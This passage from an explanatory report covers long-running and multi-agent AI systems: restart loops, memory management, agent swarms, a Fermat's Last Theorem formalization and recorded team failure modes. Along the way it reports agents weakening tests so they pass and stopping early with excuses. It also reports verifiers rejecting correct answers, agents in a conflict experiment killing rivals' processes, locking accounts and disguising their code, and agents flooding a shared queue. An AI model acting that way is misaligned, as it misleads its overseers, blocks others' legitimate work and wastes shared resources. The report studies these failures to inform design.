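The cosmology project's target was to agree with an established program to within 0.1%. But for a while the agent tested its code with only one set of physical parameters, which hid bugs that appeared with others. The code eventually agreed with the established program to within 1% on the main outputs but was not accurate enough everywhere. Mishra-Sharma adds that the agent sometimes spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted immediately. Tests keep an agent working towards whatever they measure,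 so it can miss any part of the goal they don't cover.

Many research questions, such as whether warm-up length matters, have no reference answer to test a result against. A program can still test the procedure by checking that all 90 runs finished and that no process opened the held-out data before the analysis began. A reader has to judge the quality of the paper's argument.

### Loops that restart the agent

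The "Ralph loop" automates the use of a written record. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* presents the simplest version as a script of a few lines. The script runs an agent with a fixed prompt and saves its output. When the agent stops, the script looks for an agreed completion phrase and, if the phrase is missing, runs the agent again with the same prompt.

Osmani explains in *Long-running Agents* that each round of the loop starts with an empty context, and the agent learns where the work stands by reading files that contain the plan, the progress so far and the rules. The loop therefore both resets the context and re-injects the original instructions.

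Mishra-Sharma describes a different version, available as a plugin for Claude Code. When the agent says it is done, the plugin sends it back to work with a prompt asking whether it really is. This counters what Mishra-Sharma calls "agentic laziness", in which a model finds an excuse to stop early, such as that it is getting late and the work could continue tomorrow. The example command tells the agent to continue until its program is accurate to 0.1% over the whole parameter range, and allows at most 20 rounds.

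Both versions can stop too soon because they rely on the agent to say when the task is complete, and agents tend to overrate their work. The script would be safer if it ran the tests itself and stopped only when they passed. If the agent can't reach the target, it keeps changing a program it can't improve or weakens the tests until they pass, which is why the limit on rounds and the ban on editing tests matter.

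Each restart also uses tokens. If the agent has to read 20,000 tokens of instructions, notes and code before it can start work, 20 rounds use 400,000 tokens on preparation alone. That may be a small share of the tokens used in a project lasting several days, but it would be wasteful for a task that fits comfortably in one context.

### Keeping subtasks out of the main context

A harness can keep most clutter out of the context instead of clearing it later. *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a planner whose context contains only the question, summaries of the progress so far, and short results from other parts of the system. When the planner needs information, the harness starts an executor with its own context. The executor searches, extracts the relevant evidence and returns a structured report, and the harness then deletes the executor's context. For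 difficult analysis, such as reconciling contradictory sources, the planner can start a separate reasoning session that works the same way, so the executor and the reasoning session are both in effect subagents.

Wang and colleagues tested HyMem on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and on 150 hard search questions from BrowseComp-Plus. With the model DeepSeek-V4, HyMem answered 66.7% of the GAIA questions correctly, while an ordinary agent with one growing context answered 56.6%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the scores were 61.3% and 56.6%. HyMem scored slightly lower than the ordinary agent on the easier search questions (90% against 94%) but higher on the hardest third (30% against 14%).

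The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. They did this with a different model on each benchmark.

| Version | BrowseComp-Plus, DeepSeek-V4 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.0% | 32.0% |
| Without separate reasoning sessions | 58.0% | 13.4% |
| Without managed memory | 54.0% | 13.4% |

Removing the reasoning sessions lowered the score by 5.0 points in one case and 18.6 in the other. The smaller effect is uncertain, because five points on 150 questions is seven or eight answers, and the full system's score differed by 1.7 points between this test and the main one. Removing the managed memory lowered the score at least as much. A planner that never receives the details depends on good summaries of what has already happened.

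Wang and colleagues report that HyMem used about as many tokens as the alternatives. The total text kept growing, but most of it stayed in the temporary contexts. But the method requires a model that reliably produces reports in the right format. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, HyMem scored 25.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary agent.

It also makes some errors harder to find. If the executor in the warm-up study misreads a training log and returns a confident summary, the planner cannot notice the mistake, because the log was never in its context and the executor's context is gone. The summary should therefore include the location of the original file, so the planner can send another executor to check it.

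### When plan and action fall out of step

Another risk of separating planning from execution is that the two sides may disagree about the current situation. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simple grid games, including Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A planner sets the next subgoal and an actor chooses the moves. In one case, the actor's estimate of a box's position was one column too far to the right. While trying to follow a correct plan, the actor pushed another box into an unrecoverable position.

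To measure such disagreements, both agents filled in the same short form about the state of the game, and a program compared their answers. At least one disagreement occurred in 85% of the failed games, while the actor failed to follow its subgoal in 31.1% of them. Disagreements were common in general, however, which makes the 85% figure less striking. Even when Claude Opus 5 played both roles, the two agents disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs. If each handoff carries that risk independently, 84% of games with six handoffs will contain at least one disagreement, whether or not they end in failure.

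Better evidence comes from experiments in which Li and colleagues changed what the agents knew. In the actor's role, GPT-5.6 Sol returned impossible subgoals to the planner in only 0.4% of cases. When it was given a correct description of the relevant facts, it did so in 94.5%. An equally long text without those facts had no effect.

Their remedy works without anyone knowing the true state. When the two forms differ, the program pauses the game and shows both agents the fields where they disagree. The agents discuss these, look at the game again, and revise their answers or the plan. In a group of grid tasks called MiniGrid, this raised the success rate from 38.6% to 54.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra as actor. On ordinary desktop computer tasks, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods.

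The method requires an extra form at every handoff and a discussion whenever the answers differ. Somebody also has to decide in advance which facts belong on the form. That is easy for a grid game but harder for research, where the important fact may be one nobody expected. Two agents can also agree on something false. Among models the researchers had trained to use the method in Sokoban, 77.7% to 93.5% of the pairs of forms were consistent and correct after discussion.

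A single agent can have the same problem after a compaction, if its summary doesn't match its files. The warm-up study's form might have fields for how many runs have finished, which configurations have failed, and whether anyone has opened the test data. The harness could fill in the correct answers to the first two from the files, which is better than settling a disagreement by discussion.

### Supplying a memory when the agent needs it

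An accurate record helps only if the agent consults it before making the decision it affects. In most systems, the agent has to realise it needs something from the record, write a search query and wait for the result. Zhuang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?*, gave this job to a separate process that runs alongside the agent, and tested two ways of doing it.

In the first, Hooks, a language model attaches a condition to each item when it saves it, written as a small piece of code. For example, a rule about running tests before deployment gets a condition that recognises a deployment command. When the agent is about to run such a command, the harness inserts the rule. This resembles OpenDev's event-triggered reminders, except that the developer doesn't have to foresee every situation.

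The second, Foresight, reads the task and a list of the topics in memory, predicts what the agent will ask for, and retrieves the answers in the background. If the agent later makes a matching request, the result is usually ready. Otherwise the system does an ordinary search.

Zhuang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the main agent on 173 tasks in simulated personal applications, such as finding a route to a client and announcing a meeting. They scored the agent by the share of intermediate goals it achieved. They also gave two existing memory systems extra searches at the points where personal information mattered.

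| Memory system | Score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 29.5% | 181 |
| Mem0 with extra searches | 35.3% | 330 |
| DeepSeek Harness memory | 36.5% | 147 |
| DeepSeek Harness memory with extra searches | 39.1% | 283 |
| Hooks | 41.2% | 83 |
| Foresight | 44.3% | 110 |

The extra searches helped, which suggests that the stored information was useful and the agent had often failed to search for it. But they nearly doubled the running time. With hooks, performance fell by only 0.7 points from a task's early goals to its late ones, compared with 12.2 points with Mem0. On a second benchmark, with longer chains of dependent tasks, the two methods ranked the same way for quality of work in most categories, but the agent fully completed fewer than 5% of the travel-planning tasks with either one.

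Both methods depend on predictions that can be wrong. Foresight may use tokens to retrieve things the agent never requests. A faulty condition in Hooks is more serious because the rule never appears and nothing alerts the user. Hooks also delivers each item only once per task. That is enough for a client's address, but a rule against opening the test data may matter dozens of times over 350 turns, and a compaction could remove it after its only appearance.

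## How does a team of agents divide a long task?

When a team of agents divides a task, each agent has only part of the context. Teams have done well on tasks whose parts depend little on one another, such as searching the web, and on tasks where software can check every part, such as formal mathematics. However, in the best-known comparisons where teams did better, the team probably also used more computation than the single agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dividing the work.

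### The case for teams

People who build agent teams usually give the limits of a single context as their reason. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani argues that one agent loses important details as its context grows, and that an agent responsible only for a program's data layer writes much better database code than one handling the whole program. Osmani gives no measurements, but the claim about losing details fits the evidence on long contexts.

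Dividing a task among agents can also save time. A single agent takes its steps one after another, so a task with ten times as many steps takes about ten times as long. In the warm-up study, reading 25 papers takes one agent 60 turns. Five subagents working at the same time, each reading five papers, could finish in the time of about 12 turns, plus the time the orchestrator needs to brief them and combine their summaries.

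A team can also process more text than fits in one context window. Five subagents with windows of 200,000 tokens can together hold a million tokens. Anthropic describes search as compression, in which each subagent explores one aspect of a question and passes on only the most important tokens. Separate starting points also make the search less dependent on the path taken. If a single agent reads a misleading paper first, that paper can influence every later query. In a team, the paper directly affects only the subagent that read it, and can affect the others only through the orchestrator.

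Finally, a team can assign the checking to an agent that did not do the work and has not read the reasoning behind any mistakes.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected sources. A lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.

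The lead agent then starts subagents, typically three to five at once, and writes a brief for each. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, says that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. For the warm-up study, the lead agent might ask one subagent to find published comparisons of warm-up lengths in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. It could request a table of model sizes, warm-up lengths and final errors, restrict the search to papers that report their settings, and exclude other parts of the learning-rate schedule, which another subagent is covering.

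Each subagent works in a loop. It reviews what it has found and what is still missing, chooses the next search, runs it, and revises its view based on the results. It can make three or more tool calls at once. When it finishes, it returns condensed findings to the lead agent, which decides whether the question needs more research. Once the lead agent has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, according to *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a summary by the software company ZenML.

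Early versions delegated badly. They started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with constant updates. Anthropic corrected this mainly by rewriting the prompts. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank high in search results) over academic papers and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on judging sources, which helped. Poor tool descriptions caused further errors, so the company had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite its description. Agents using the new description finished tasks in 40% less time.

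Running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The system was especially good at broad questions with many independent parts. For example, when asked for every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the question among subagents and found the answers. A single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed to find them.

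### Teamwork or extra computation

A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40 points to 76. The gain did not come from using a stronger model, since the subagents ran on the smaller of the two.

It probably used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a later summary of the post, also reports that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance on a browsing evaluation.

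That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between tokens used and score, which is very strong but does not show what caused the higher scores. If teams both use more tokens and score higher, the data cannot show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work and how much from computing more. Separating the two requires comparing the team with a single agent that has the same token budget, which other researchers have since done.

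Supporters of teams can reply that a single agent could not have used those tokens well, because the board-member question probably requires reading more text than fits in a 200,000-token window. This argument is reasonable for an agent whose harness cuts off its context, but weaker for one that can compact its context or restart from notes. Anthropic recommends teams for valuable tasks that involve a lot of parallel work, more information than one window holds, or many complex tools. Someone choosing between a team and a longer run by one agent needs to know which explanation is right.

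### A thousand agents and one theorem

A much larger team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including those a human reader would skip.

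Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete formalization of the theorem, from September 2026. In the early attempts, agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated one another's work. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements each theorem depends on. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on instead of relying on their own memory. After the move, dozens of agents finished the formalization in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher about what to do first. They wrote about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean.

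In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical proof, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the September team had proved.

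The harness consisted mostly of ordinary software tools. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, and Lean with its main mathematical library, Mathlib. Each ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. In earlier tests on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The agents coordinated through a shared Postgres database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. If two helpers try to claim the same task at once, a database transaction can ensure that only one succeeds. The prompt included instructions for the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts, and for the helpers to ask the lead agent when a task was unclear. Otherwise, the agents decided how to organise the work.

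Each agent wrote its proofs on a separate Git branch (its own working copy of the project), checked them with Lean, and submitted them to the shared main branch, where a grader checked them again. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to continue. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run without these reminders, so their effect is unknown.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long. Each agent wrote an average of 2 million tokens. At the same speed, a single agent would need more than three years to write as much as the whole team, although it would not have to coordinate with anyone and might need to write less.

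The November team had a newer model, a list of milestones and some lemmas from the finished proof. Any of these could have saved time, so the two runs don't show that a thousand agents work better than dozens. The milestones also left the lead agent less to do, since they already broke the theorem into smaller goals. Still, the November run shows that a very large team can use general tools to keep a shared project on course for more than a day. The first teams could not do this even on a smaller scale.

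### Why a machine-checked proof suits a team

In a formal proof, an agent can use another agent's result without knowing how it was proved. If one agent proves a lemma about elliptic curves, another needs only its exact statement. The statement is short and, unlike a summary of a paper, leaves out nothing that the next proof requires. Prove2Me therefore keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents can work at once without editing the same text.

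Lean also prevents a faulty proof from spreading. If a helper makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof and the error message shows where it failed, so the other agents don't have to judge whether the helper is competent or still pursuing the right goal. This matters a great deal with a thousand agents, because if each had a 1% chance of contributing an undetected error, there would almost certainly be at least one (the chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

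The goal is hard to distort. For the September proof, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An agent could still waste time on a useless lemma, but the check would fail if it replaced the theorem with an easier one.

Lean doesn't check whether a proof is short, clear or useful to mathematicians. According to Anthropic's guide to the September proof, it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The November proof was much shorter, which suggests the September one contained a lot of avoidable material.

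Software suits this approach less well. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote the compiler mentioned earlier, which has about 100,000 lines of code and cost $20,000. Tests can't cover every program a compiler might have to translate. Agents writing software also interfere with one another more. Cursor found that when two of its agents changed the same file, each tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon its own. It now has a neutral agent resolve such conflicts, and records design decisions in shared documents that the code refers to.

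The phases of the warm-up study differ in the same way. A team could share the 90 training runs, because a program can check whether each run used the right settings and finished. Helpers could also read the papers in parallel, but no program can confirm that their summaries include the details that later turn out to matter. Interpreting the results is even harder to divide, because it depends on all the runs together.

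### Training a model to delegate

A developer can also train a model to delegate instead of relying on prompts. The best-documented example so far is Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system in its collection whose developer had publicly described training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning.

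Moonshot AI calls the resulting team an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines this as a team whose orchestrator creates subagents during the run, chooses each one's role, model, tools and brief, and can run many of them at once.

In *Kimi K2.5*, Kimi Team (2026) trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treated their reports much like tool call results. Training all the agents together would have made it difficult to assign credit, because a team can reach the right answer despite one subagent's mistake, or fail although most of its subagents did well. To save computation, training began with small subagents and later moved to larger ones.

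The reward for each attempt has three parts:

*r* = *λ*₁*r*ₚₐᵣₐₗₗₑₗ + *λ*₂*r*_finish + *r*_perf

The last term measures how well the team solved the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because without it the model tended to settle into doing everything itself. With that reward alone, the orchestrator could score well by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the solution.

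Kimi Team also limited the number of "critical steps" in each attempt, which approximates how long the attempt takes rather than how much work it involves. When the orchestrator starts a group of subagents, only the slowest one counts. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 steps in total. Splitting the longest job between two subagents that take 20 steps each reduces the count to 21. Adding more subagents to the shorter jobs doesn't reduce the count.

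The training tasks required either searching many independent sources or following several lines of reasoning, and were difficult to finish within the limits one step at a time. The prompts did not include instructions to work in parallel. The model learned to do so because delegation improved its results, and the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training.

### Kimi's results with and without the swarm

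Kimi Team used three tests to compare the swarm with a single agent running the same model. In BrowseComp, agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web, and in WideSearch they collect large numbers of facts. The company's own test includes reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

| Test | Single agent | Single agent that discards old history | Swarm |
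|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot AI's in-house test | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 17.8 points higher than the plain single agent. Most of that improvement doesn't require a team, at least on this test, because a single agent gained 14.3 points just by discarding its accumulated history to make room. The swarm's advantage over one agent with a managed context was only 3.5 points.

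The WideSearch gain may have a similar explanation. According to a copy of the model's documentation published by DeepInfra, the single agent had no context management on that test, and any task that overflowed the agent's context window counted as a failure. The largest remaining gap is on the in-house test, but Moonshot AI designed the tasks in that test to reward parallel work.

Kimi Team argue that a swarm manages context better than discarding context does, because each subagent keeps its own details and sends only relevant results to the orchestrator. They report that the swarm was more accurate on BrowseComp and took far fewer critical steps, a measure that leaves out most of the work done in parallel. Morph's *Kimi K2.5*, a software vendor's account, gives the limits on this test as 15 steps for the main agent and 100 for each subagent. If the main agent started ten subagents at once,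 the swarm could take up to 1,015 steps, of which only 115 would count as critical. The result is therefore good evidence that the swarm saves time, but not that it makes better use of computation.

To reach a given score on WideSearch, the swarm needed at most a third of the single agent's execution time, and that fraction fell to a quarter or less as the target score rose. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes the same savings in critical steps, so they may not match elapsed time exactly. It also reports that total running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

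The next version, Kimi K2.6, can run up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reports that its orchestrator also reassigns work when a subagent fails or stalls. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how it changed the training. At full size, both versions average only about 13 to 15 steps per agent, so a swarm that large mostly does short tasks. In the warm-up study, such a swarm would suit looking up details in 25 papers better than the 180 turns of launching, monitoring and repairing experiments.

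## What goes wrong when agents hand work to one another?

Teams have done best on tasks whose results fit in a short message, such as a fact from a website or the statement of a lemma. Most research also depends on assumptions and small choices that agents rarely write down. When one agent hands such work to another, the second agent may misunderstand it, build on a mistake in it, or reject something correct.

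### The case for a single agent

Cognition's post "Don't Build Multi-Agents", by co-founder Walden Yan, is the best-known argument against splitting work between agents. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes its two principles: "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", and "actions carry implicit decisions", which cause trouble when they conflict. A trace is the complete record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

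In Yan's example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It asks one subagent to make the background and another to make the bird. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird doesn't move like the one in the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that don't belong together. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares this to a game of telephone.

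Giving both subagents the user's full request doesn't solve the problem, as Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Both now know which game they are building, but one may draw in blocky pixels and the other in a smooth cartoon style. Both styles fit the request, which left the style open, but they clash because neither subagent could see what the other was doing. A single agent can see its earlier choices when it makes the next one, so Cognition recommended keeping the work in one continuous thread.

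The same thing could happen in the warm-up study. Suppose an orchestrator splits the training runs by model size and tells two subagents to include a warm-up of 500 steps. The small models train for 10,000 steps and the large ones for 40,000. The subagent with the small models uses 500 steps. The other subagent reasons that 500 steps is 5% of a small model's training, so it gives its large models 5% too, or 2,000 steps. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst receives a table that gives both warm-up lengths the same label, and may conclude that large models respond differently to warm-up.

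A more careful plan would have settled that question in advance, but it couldn't settle every choice that comes up during the work. When a run crashes, one subagent might lower the learning rate while the other reduces the number of examples per update, and neither may think the change is worth reporting.

### Better briefs, shared files and full traces

A structured brief, like those in Anthropic's research system, can prevent the Super Mario mistake by stating the objective and boundaries. It helps less with the clash of styles, because the orchestrator can specify only the choices it has identified as important.

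Shared files let agents record such choices as they make them, though a file contains only what somebody thought to write down. O'Reilly's *Why multi-agent systems need memory engineering* argues that memory, rather than messaging, determines whether a team is coordinated. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company in which every role could read the same lasting memo. The agents then stopped behaving like a distributed organisation and started behaving like a group editing one note. So a shared file seems to work partly by making the team more like a single agent.

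Cognition's remedy is to pass on the full trace, which includes the choices that nobody thought to mention. But the experiments in the warm-up study add 240,000 tokens, more than the analyst's 200,000-token context window can hold. A full trace also exposes the analyst to any drift in the experimenter's behaviour. A summary avoids both problems but can't contain more information about the work than the trace did. A formal argument for single agents relies on the same limit.

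According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another.

### Failures in recorded runs

Yan's game illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined what went wrong in early teams. They collected 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent systems on tasks including programming, mathematics and general assistance.

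Human experts read 150 of the records, noted whatever went wrong without a fixed list, and grouped their notes into 14 failure modes. They refined the definitions until annotators working independently mostly chose the same labels, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the whole collection, and its agreement score with the experts was 0.77.

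| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), straying from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

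Only about 3% of the failures were cases of an agent withholding information or ignoring another agent's input. This seems to count against Cognition's argument, although unstated decisions are hard to label because they leave no message in the record. In the mismatch in warm-up lengths, for instance, both subagents would appear to be doing their jobs.

A single agent can also repeat steps, stop too early or act against its own reasoning, so even the middle category includes failures that don't require a second agent. O'Reilly cites an earlier figure for that category, 36.9%, as evidence that teams fail because they can't share state, but the labels don't show that. Finding out how many of the failures come from dividing the work would have required labeling single-agent runs of the same tasks.

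Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on one set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and reorganizing the agents to strengthen checking raised it to 40.6%. These design changes helped, but the system still failed most of the tasks.

The teams ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones, but the labels are still useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to investigation agents running on newer models and found that incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi K2, the figures were 83% and 43%. Some of that gap is expected, because a run that ends in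 a wrong answer has usually passed a faulty check.

### Messages that nobody checks

Newer agents still tend to believe what other agents tell them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and found no case in which an agent tested another agent's factual claim by fetching a document again or repeating a query. Agents did sometimes redo a calculation.

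One agent's browser tool was switched off, so it reported that it had no web access, even though it could retrieve pages with a script. Other agents tend to accept a false report like this, and nobody tries again.

Lead agents contacted colleagues mainly when the prompt said which documents those colleagues held. In an antitrust case, the lead reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead had never asked that agent. Leads also submitted their work before replies arrived, more often in larger teams. When they delegated a task, they sometimes dropped or changed its limits, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. The rule about test data in the warm-up study could be lost in the same way, during a handoff instead of a compaction.

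The agents in this study worked for different people or organisations and could not open one another's files, so they had to take some things on trust. Agents on an ordinary team usually share a user and often share files, which makes checking easier. But the agents in the study had aligned interests in 374 of the 488 scenarios, so conflicts of interest can't explain most of the results.

Another weakness of a role pipeline is that each stage makes the result look more finished. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking whether the evidence had any substance.

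Ordinary software can do some of this checking. *Maat* (2026) proposes fixed tests at every handoff, such as whether all required fields are present and whether entities are consistent across messages. It matches these tests to the failure modes described by Cemri and colleagues only in principle, and doesn't claim to have solved them. In the warm-up study, a program could reject any result that doesn't state the number of warm-up steps, the total steps, the learning rate and the batch size. The analyst would then see that "500 steps" had two meanings. The program couldn't detect differences in details that have no field.

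### When a role becomes its own goal

An agent whose only job is to check the others may keep sending back correct answers, a problem Shen and colleagues call over-rejection. Asking for more certainty always fits the verifier's role, but the team has to accept an answer at some point. An agent that sees only its own role has no reason to consider whether another round is worthwhile.

A verifier can lower a team's accuracy even if it spots errors better than chance. Suppose 80% of the team's first answers are right, and the verifier rejects 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It then sends back right answers in 24% of tasks and wrong ones in 12%. If the agents spoil 40% of the right answers sent back to them and fix 30% of the wrong ones, the team loses 9.6 percentage points and gains 3.6, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. On harder tasks, where only 40% of first answers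 are right, the same verifier and revision rates would raise accuracy from 40% to 46%.

In Shen and colleagues' experiments with a single search agent, an untrained checker lowered the score on five of seven sets of questions. The score fell by 5.3 points on one set of simple questions and rose by 6.2 on one set that required several linked facts. But it also fell slightly on the hardest set, so easy questions don't fully explain the drops. The checker may also have judged answers badly or given unhelpful feedback.

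Anthropic's evaluator at first approved faulty work. Telling a verifier to be stricter would make it less likely to do this but more likely to reject good work. Concrete criteria can help with both errors, but another agent or program also needs the power to end disputes between the verifier and the agent whose work it checks.

### Agents as peers

In many teams, an orchestrator can settle disagreements. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to cooperate mostly as equals. In one that went well, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they coordinated through a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter made the final decisions.

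The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of its findings were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the same areas. Each method found flaws the other missed, and they had only 12 findings in common.

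Writing one program together is harder for agents than looking for flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which had to be merged into the shared program to take effect. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

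Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got its changes merged. All the games were bad. Assigning roles in the prompt, or naming one agent as chief executive, made little difference. This suggests that putting an agent in charge helps only if it can keep the parts consistent.

Another experiment, which bears directly on research, asked four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that, combined with the others', favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After a discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time, over 400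 trials per model.

Agents either didn't mention what only they knew or dropped it once the others agreed. In the warm-up study, four readers might all report that warm-up made little difference in well-known experiments. If only one has noticed that those experiments used unusually low learning rates, the group may never give that detail enough weight. A brief could ask every reader to list facts that count against the apparent consensus, although Anthropic did not test this.

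The problems were worse when agents received incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Each agent assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents shut down one another's processes, locked accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. 98% of the 120 Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

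A team with one user should rarely face such an extreme conflict. But an orchestrator could create a milder one by asking one subagent to keep the training code unchanged, so that results stay comparable, and asking another to make the code faster.

Better models have helped with some of these problems, but unevenly. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at getting its code merged, but it sometimes locked the other agents out before it ended the conflict with them. Kimi's agent swarm seems to support Epoch AI's prediction that developers will train models to work together.

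### Mistakes that spread

Agents running the same model often make the same choice, so they may not correct one another as people who disagree can. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

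This becomes dangerous when agents share a resource. In a test with a limited job queue, agents that couldn't coordinate began checking the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. If the warm-up study's runs shared a cluster of processors, several experimenters could block one another in the same way, even if each followed a sensible plan.

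Agreement between copies of the same model is weaker evidence when they are prone to the same mistakes. If five copies each had an independent 10% chance of misreading a paper, all five would misread it about once in 100,000 times. If the mistake comes from something they share, such as an ambiguous table and the same training, all five could misread it nearly one time in ten. A second reader running the same model therefore adds less assurance than a second person would, unless it has different evidence or a different task.

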